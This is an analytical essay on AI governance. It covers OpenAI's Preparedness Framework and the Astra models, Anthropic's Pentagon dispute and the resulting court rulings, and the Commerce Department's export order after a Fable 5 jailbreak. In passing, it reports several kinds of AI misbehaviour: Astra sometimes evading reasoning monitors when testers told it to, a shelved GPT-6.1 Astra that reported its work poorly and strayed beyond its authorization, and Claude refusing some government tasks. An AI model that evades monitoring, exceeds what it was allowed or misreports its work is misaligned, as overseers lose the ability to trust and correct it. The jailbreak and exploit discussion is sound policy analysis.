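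Each programme's documents were coded on ten points in two separate passes, both with the help of an AI model. Nine of the ten programmes stated who was eligible, but the terms were vaguer about what happened after admission. Six programmes did not state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether anyone used the access or what came of it. Five to seven, depending on the pass, did not say who was liable for how researchers used the model. The counts differed because some terms gave account holders administrative duties without mentioning liability.

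Ten programmes are too few to support a general rate, and both passes relied on a model, so they could share the same mistakes. The eligibility finding is solid enough, since both passes agreed and the documents are public. Lavinda expected to find many hidden conditions for admission but reports that she did not, which makes her other findings more credible.

The missing terms mostly concern the user's responsibility for what happens after admission. The study did not record whether programmes give refused applicants reasons or a way to appeal, so it can't show whether Daybreak is unusual in this respect. It does show that a programme can have clear rules on who may apply without specifying who is responsible for the results.

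### How a test result becomes an access rule

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023, to decide how tightly to restrict a model. The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of further AI. For each, it defines two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's staff test a new model and compare the results with the definitions. If the model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release, and if it reaches Critical, during development too.

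These safeguards block some legitimate work, and Daybreak allows part of that work for people OpenAI trusts. The framework determines when OpenAI must restrict a model but lets OpenAI choose the exceptions.

OpenAI can apply a level to a model before it has proof that the model meets it. GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model rated High for cybersecurity. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution (Fortune, 2026).

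OpenAI did the same with Astra, an unreleased model, at the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

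On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and gave some of the evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

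This is strong evidence of skill, but whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI judged cautiously, but if it had decided that they were too few, no outside body could have used the framework to correct it.

The judgement about safeguards was even harder to check. On the same day, OpenAI concluded that Astra's protections "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it released the model on 3 September. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs filters around the model. The company did not state what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

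OpenAI did publish some evidence against its own safeguards, which include monitoring the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this monitoring had become less reliable with Astra, which could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

At release, the public version of Astra could review code for flaws but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work and promised that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Nearly three months later, most Blue users could still use Astra only with the standard safeguards. There may be good security reasons for the delay, but Blue users had no way to make OpenAI disclose its reasons.

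Customers could not repeat the most important tests either, because the version they could buy refused the tasks. They had to rely on OpenAI's report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to the report. On 22 September, for instance, it corrected scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. Readers can follow these corrections, but OpenAI still has to find most of the errors itself.

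### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model fell short in how it reported its work to users and at "staying within scope and authorization." The second shortcoming means that the model might do more than its user had allowed.

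The decision probably cost OpenAI money, since it was competing with Anthropic for business customers and raising funds from investors. This is evidence that a company can restrain itself, but weaker evidence that the framework was the reason, because the explanation quoted by Bloomberg mentions no threshold that the model failed. The framework may have required the decision, or managers may have disliked the product. Outsiders had even less evidence than with Astra, since an unreleased model has no customers who could test the claim.

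On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg reports that by then the company had resumed training its most capable models after a brief pause, with their internet access cut off. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical for cybersecurity, and Astra is also OpenAI's first public model rated High for speeding up AI development. Ordinary ChatGPT subscribers can use both. The possibility of a Critical rating had stopped work inside the company in August, but by November a model for everyday tasks had that rating. A Critical rating doesn't keep a model from the public if OpenAI considers the safeguards good enough.

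### Who inside OpenAI can overrule a decision

Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's executives make the decision and may reject the advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information about the decision, and the board can reverse it. That version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change.

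The safety committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for the change. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The committee, which belongs to the Foundation, can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the framework would allow it. On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

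On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's trust, which does not rule on individual models. Its independence is less certain. At the time of the change, the Foundation and the corporation had almost the same directors, and only the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's. OpenAI's announcements about Astra on 7 August, 1 September and 3 September mention neither the board nor the committee. Either may have examined the release closely, but the public can't tell whether it asked for changes or let the release go ahead unchanged.

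OpenAI has some accountability to public officials, because the attorneys general can question it about these arrangements and take it to court if it breaks their conditions. But those conditions cover how OpenAI governs itself and whether it releases a model safely, and do not give a security researcher whom Daybreak has refused any right to a hearing.

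## Anthropic's refusal of some military uses

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. Anthropic was refusing an elected government, which had more power to respond than a security researcher whom OpenAI turns away. The government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

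### The contract dispute

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited the two disputed uses.

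In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Under Secretary Emil Michael by email for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not caught up with AI surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By that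 account, the two sides were arguing only about who would decide on future operations, not about any planned one.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

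Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

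The two sides still kept negotiating. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." They never reached a deal. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

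OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement of 8 July, which says the company's contracts forbid the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for "high-stakes automated decisions". This looks at least as strict as what Anthropic wanted, but it is OpenAI's summary, not the contract itself. The clauses may forbid only what the law already forbids, which would leave the Pentagon free to use the technology for any lawful purpose. If they forbid more, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much the same limits that it treated as a threat when Anthropic asked for them. Amodei took the first view in an internal memo that dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater",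 and he apologised for the memo after it leaked.

### What the designations do in law

Hegseth used two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might spy on or disrupt a national security system, for example by sabotaging it or planting harmful functions in it. These systems include those used for intelligence, commanding forces and weapons. The secretary can exclude a designated company from supplying them, directly or through a contractor. He must first consult procurement officials and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and he must notify Congress.

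The statute does not allow Hegseth to bar a company from civilian agencies or to order military contractors to stop all business with it. Under the statute, a contractor that builds missile software might have to remove Claude from that software, but Hegseth's announcement would also have stopped it from using Claude to write job advertisements. Anthropic objected the same day that he had no authority for this wider ban. It later estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

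The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It also lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier and keep its products out of contractors' work for the department. Challenges to this designation go to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. In both, it argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers, punished the company for its public statements and denied it a fair chance to respond.

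### The rulings

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. In deciding whether the designation was retaliation, she concluded that the government would not have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying anything in public. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance in that time. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

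The memo also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this and instead cited the risk that a future version might contain hidden changes. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the only difference was that the government did not trust Anthropic.

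The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that heard the other case, was more sympathetic to the government. On 8 April it declined to suspend the second designation. It was reluctant to manage military purchasing during a war, and it called Anthropic's likely loss "relatively contained", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

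MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its contractual limits by training them into the model, and that Claude had already refused some tasks for government users. The majority therefore found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". It did not require malicious intent, holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

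Katsas's worry is a good reason not to put Claude in a weapon, because a model trained to avoid one task may well refuse a similar one at a bad moment. But the evidence of past refusals looks thin. The refusals Judge Lin examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The Pentagon could also have tested Claude Gov for unwanted refusals, or bought another model and told its contractors to do the same.

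Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to reach an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
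| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Is Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, it does not meet the definition | Yes, even without hostile intent |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
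| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force |

Contractors must therefore still keep Claude out of the defence work that the second designation covers, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised in October. The attempt to stop them from doing any business with Anthropic failed.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing. His evidence is that the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is suggestive but a small sample.

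Most outside groups that joined the litigation supported Anthropic. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, technology trade associations, former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Rocco warned in *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk* that the designation could stifle American innovators. Before the September ruling, the government had one outside supporter in the D.C. Circuit, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

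### Whether officials should decide every lawful use

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that those decisions belong to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". This argument appeals to what Scharpf calls "government by the people", and it is a serious one because voters can remove a president who misuses the army but cannot remove Amodei.

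Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the more careful case that Anthropic overreached. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses when the military depends on it. The Pentagon did depend on Claude to some extent, since it used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

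Two incidents support Thayer's view. Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He also said that, in a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed Anthropic had no objection to that use. The company presumably meant the exception as a concession, but an officer would still have to phone a supplier for permission during an attack.

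Michael went further on CNBC in November, saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The district court's findings describe a much narrower disagreement, because Anthropic had agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two limits.

If the government's principle means that officials decide what the military does and buy only from suppliers who accept this, any administration could apply it to any supplier without much harm. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor. But the government also claimed the power to punish a supplier for refusing. With that power, one president could blacklist a cloud company for refusing to help compile a list of gun owners, and the next could do the same to a company that refused to help list protesters.

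Limiting the power to lawful uses offers less protection than it seems to, because the government's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, and a court may not rule on the question for years. Elections are also a poor check on secret surveillance, because voters cannot judge a programme they do not know exists.

### Whether a supplier may refuse the state

Anthropic did not claim a right to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. In March Anthropic said its two limits concerned "high-level usage areas", not decisions about particular operations.

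Anthropic's argument about weapons is based on its knowledge of how reliable its models are. A manufacturer that thinks its brakes will fail on a heavy truck should say so, and any administration has reason to listen. But the Pentagon can run its own tests and might reasonably accept a risk that Anthropic would not. The argument also gets weaker as the models become more reliable.

The argument is that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". An agency may lawfully hold records on millions of people but learn little from them because nobody has time to read them all. A model could read all the records and write a profile of each person without the agency collecting anything new. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't address this concern, because Anthropic was worried about surveillance that might be legal.

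A right to refuse also has drawbacks if every supplier has it. If all the companies with frontier models adopted Anthropic's limits, they would together ban uses that Congress allows. Another company might refuse to let its model help defend an ally that the company's owner dislikes. Such refusals would do the most damage during a war, when the military has no time to replace the supplier.

The right to refuse is much easier to defend when the supplier states its limits before the sale and the government can buy elsewhere. Anthropic largely met both conditions. Its limits had been in the usage policy from the start, including under President Biden, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Such a refusal keeps the company out of a use it objects to but doesn't decide the matter for anyone else. The proposed phone calls are harder to defend because they would have left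 Anthropic making decisions during operations.

Anthropic's refusal also could not protect Americans from surveillance, because the Pentagon could use another company's model for it. Only Congress could set a limit that applied to every supplier and every administration. OpenAI supports legislation on the most dangerous military uses of AI and says that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

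## The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down both models for every customer the same day, and the department withdrew the order on 30 June. In the Pentagon dispute, the government was a customer arguing over its own use of Claude, whereas with this order it claimed power over other customers' use under an export control law.

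### The eighteen days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, share an underlying model. At release, anyone could use Fable 5, but only selected Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which was less restricted. Fable 5's safeguards blocked most cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

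Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, for both Americans and foreigners. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* mentions reports of a ninety-minute ultimatum. The models were still online at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before sending either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so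 it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to a list of approved US organisations and their foreign employees. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* puts the number of organisations at more than 100. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, and on 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide.

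### The evidence about the jailbreak

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or pull the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in Anthropic's product.

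Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it reviewed had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. The two accounts could both be true, although Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thought they could not (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). Anthropic may have refused to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people because the evidence was verbal and the flaws looked minor.

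Anthropic described its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

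Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report and a few subscriptions could repeat the tests. Christakis also cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later considered the document misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the capabilities it described. The claim that other models could do the same is therefore probably right.

It doesn't fully answer the government's concern, though, because officials could reasonably worry that a method which got Fable 5 to do one forbidden task would also get it to do a much worse one. Anthropic replied that its filters deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that this jailbreak had unlocked only requests of that kind. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

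Before the withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. If so, the new filter mostly changed which model answered.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter tied the withdrawal of the order to commitments by the company, according to DW. These commitments may have mattered more than the filter. Anthropic reported that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards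 were already that good, the better filter is unlikely to have been the main reason for lifting the order.

Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Another company could not tell from this whether its own model was safe from an order. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale of jailbreak severity that would be more precise. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. Based on Anthropic's test results, the June jailbreak would score low on the first measure.

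### How an export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and a company that wants to export one checks whether it needs a licence for the destination.

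In an is-informed letter, the bureau privately tells one company that a named item now needs a licence, without first adding the item to its control list. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that precedes an ordinary rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule.

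Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, the bureau can send an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), Commerce can set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

The order covered every foreigner, although the regulation is about spies in named countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground. The best defence of the order's breadth is that a Russian intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Paris more easily than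 he can smuggle a rack of chips, though this is a reason to check who the customers are. Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the order was so broad.

The order relied on the deemed export rule to cover people inside the United States. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco gives a model's parameters to an Indian colleague, Commerce can treat this as an export to India. Lawful permanent residents of the US do not count as foreign persons.

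None of these provisions lets Commerce stop an American from using an American model at home. Christakis considers other legal powers and finds none better suited. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared emergency that comes largely from abroad, the Defense Production Act is designed to direct production, and no agency can recall an AI model as the Food and Drug Administration can recall a medicine. He concludes that officials wanted the models offline for everyone and used the one legal tool that was ready. In the 1990s, export rules on strong encryption likewise restricted foreigners and left Americans free to use it.

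Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so the government got a complete shutdown that it had no clear power to order. If the company had already verified everyone's nationality, Americans would have kept access to Fable 5, and an American criminal could still have used the jailbreak on it.

### Whether answering a prompt releases a model

Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its customers exchange text with it and never receive its parameters. The order was valid as applied to ordinary customers only if exchanging text with the model counts as exporting or releasing it. No earlier export control had treated access to an AI model as an export or release.

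Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against treating access as an export. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology does not count if it reveals nothing about the technology itself. The bureau has also long held that a foreigner who uses American software over the cloud does not receive an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's lawyers cite three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website when the order came out.

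Ordinary software is also a useful comparison. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which the machine runs and people can barely follow. Giving source code to a foreigner inside the US can be a deemed export, but the regulations expressly exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source. So handing over object code is not a release merely because the recipient might be able to reconstruct the source with a lot of work.

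Commerce's strongest counterargument depends on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Each answer could then count as a small piece of the technology, and enough answers would amount to a transfer. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of copying its models' abilities through distillation.

This argument is serious when a laboratory sends millions of questions, but much weaker when a Canadian lawyer asks for help with a contract. The comparison with object code suggests that the regulations would not treat the lawyer's use as a release. The argument also doesn't fit the reason for the order, because officials acted in response to a jailbreak, and a jailbreak is dangerous even if nobody copies the model.

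Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could instead argue that the controlled item is the model's answer. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and these include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for someone in Moscow, the code would clearly have reached a foreigner, so nobody would need to argue about whether the model had. But this theory covers only dangerous answers, and Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole. To justify that requirement, Rozenshtein notes, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which the two sides disputed.

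Commerce had a stronger case for applying the order to foreign employees who handled the parameters directly, because a person can actually receive a file of parameters. Even so, applying it to them risked shutting out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Members of Congress had also noticed the gap in the law. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt, so the vote doesn't prove that Commerce lacked the power. But together with the bureau's own published opinions, it makes the order look unlawful as applied to most of the people it affected.

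### Users outside the United States

Foreign customers lost Fable 5 at the same time as Americans, but some waited longer to get the models back. Lutnick approved only American organisations on 26 June, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when foreign members of Glasswing could use Mythos 5 again. During the wait, foreign suppliers still had software flaws to fix, for example in the systems used by European hospitals.

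European politicians took the order as a warning about depending on American technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on it could be "unplugged overnight", and a spokesperson for the European Commission said the episode illustrated Europe's need for more technological sovereignty. Christakis, who teaches law in Grenoble, rejects the charge that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe, since Americans lost the models too. But he criticises the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by the danger they posed, so that it barred a French engineer defending a power station from using the model but not an American who wanted to attack one.

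The order was also hard to reconcile with the administration's other policies. A week earlier, a presidential memorandum had told security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system American forces depend on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic do this to allied governments. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" when the administration was loosening controls on advanced chips for China.

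Many security professionals thought the shutdown hurt defenders more than attackers. Krikorian reports that more than 80 of them, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless because comparable capabilities existed elsewhere. His company had fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found in one release of Firefox. These critics know what defenders need but were poorly placed to judge the jailbreak. Luta Security, a firm that also campaigned against the order, conceded that colleagues who shared its view had not yet read the Amazon paper.

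### The case for speed and secrecy

Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account, and a public rule would have taken months. If the officials were right that the model could be turned into a weapon, a notice describing the weakness would have told attackers where to look. An unnecessary shutdown interrupts people's work, but the company can end it within a day, while an attack on a water system may do irreversible harm. Officials who had to decide on a Friday evening with incomplete evidence had good reason to risk an unnecessary shutdown rather than an attack.

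Christakis adds that European authorities would have faced pressure to act on a similar warning. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

But this argument supports keeping the jailbreak secret from the public, not from Anthropic, which had to fix it. Lutnick could have sent the evidence with the letter. Urgency may excuse withholding the reasons over a weekend, but Lutnick's order ran "until further notice" and did not specify what Anthropic had to do to end it. A law could allow emergency orders but have them lapse after ten days unless officials defend them before a judge.

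The secrecy also hurt the government, because it left people guessing at the motive. Anthropic was still fighting Hegseth's supply chain designation in court, and Hegseth responded to the order by writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Commerce may well have acted only because of the jailbreak, but publishing its reasons would have been the simplest way to show that.

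### Who could check the order

The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place before the order against Anthropic and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could therefore ban the models on its own, while a request to use them again would normally have gone to three other departments for review.

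Members of the committee asked Kessler about Jassy's reported warning. He replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When they pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He did not produce an assessment, so the committee could not judge the quality of the evaluation.

Four House members from both parties had already written to Lutnick on 18 June. In the letter, reproduced in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked him twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They wanted to know whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and who in the administration would decide to restore access. Section 4817(b)(2)(B) of the law Lutnick had cited requires an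 interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control, and the members asked on what basis he had bypassed this requirement if he had not complied.

A forum in Bovens's sense ought to ask these questions, but four members of Congress cannot force a cabinet secretary to answer them or suspend his order. The committee at the July hearing had a little more leverage, because Kessler's bureau wanted its enforcement budget raised from $122 million to $301 million. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

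Anthropic had sued the Pentagon, but this time it chose to negotiate. A lawsuit would probably have kept its best models offline for longer. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion is a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5 overnight. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to set the order aside. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports, and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute.

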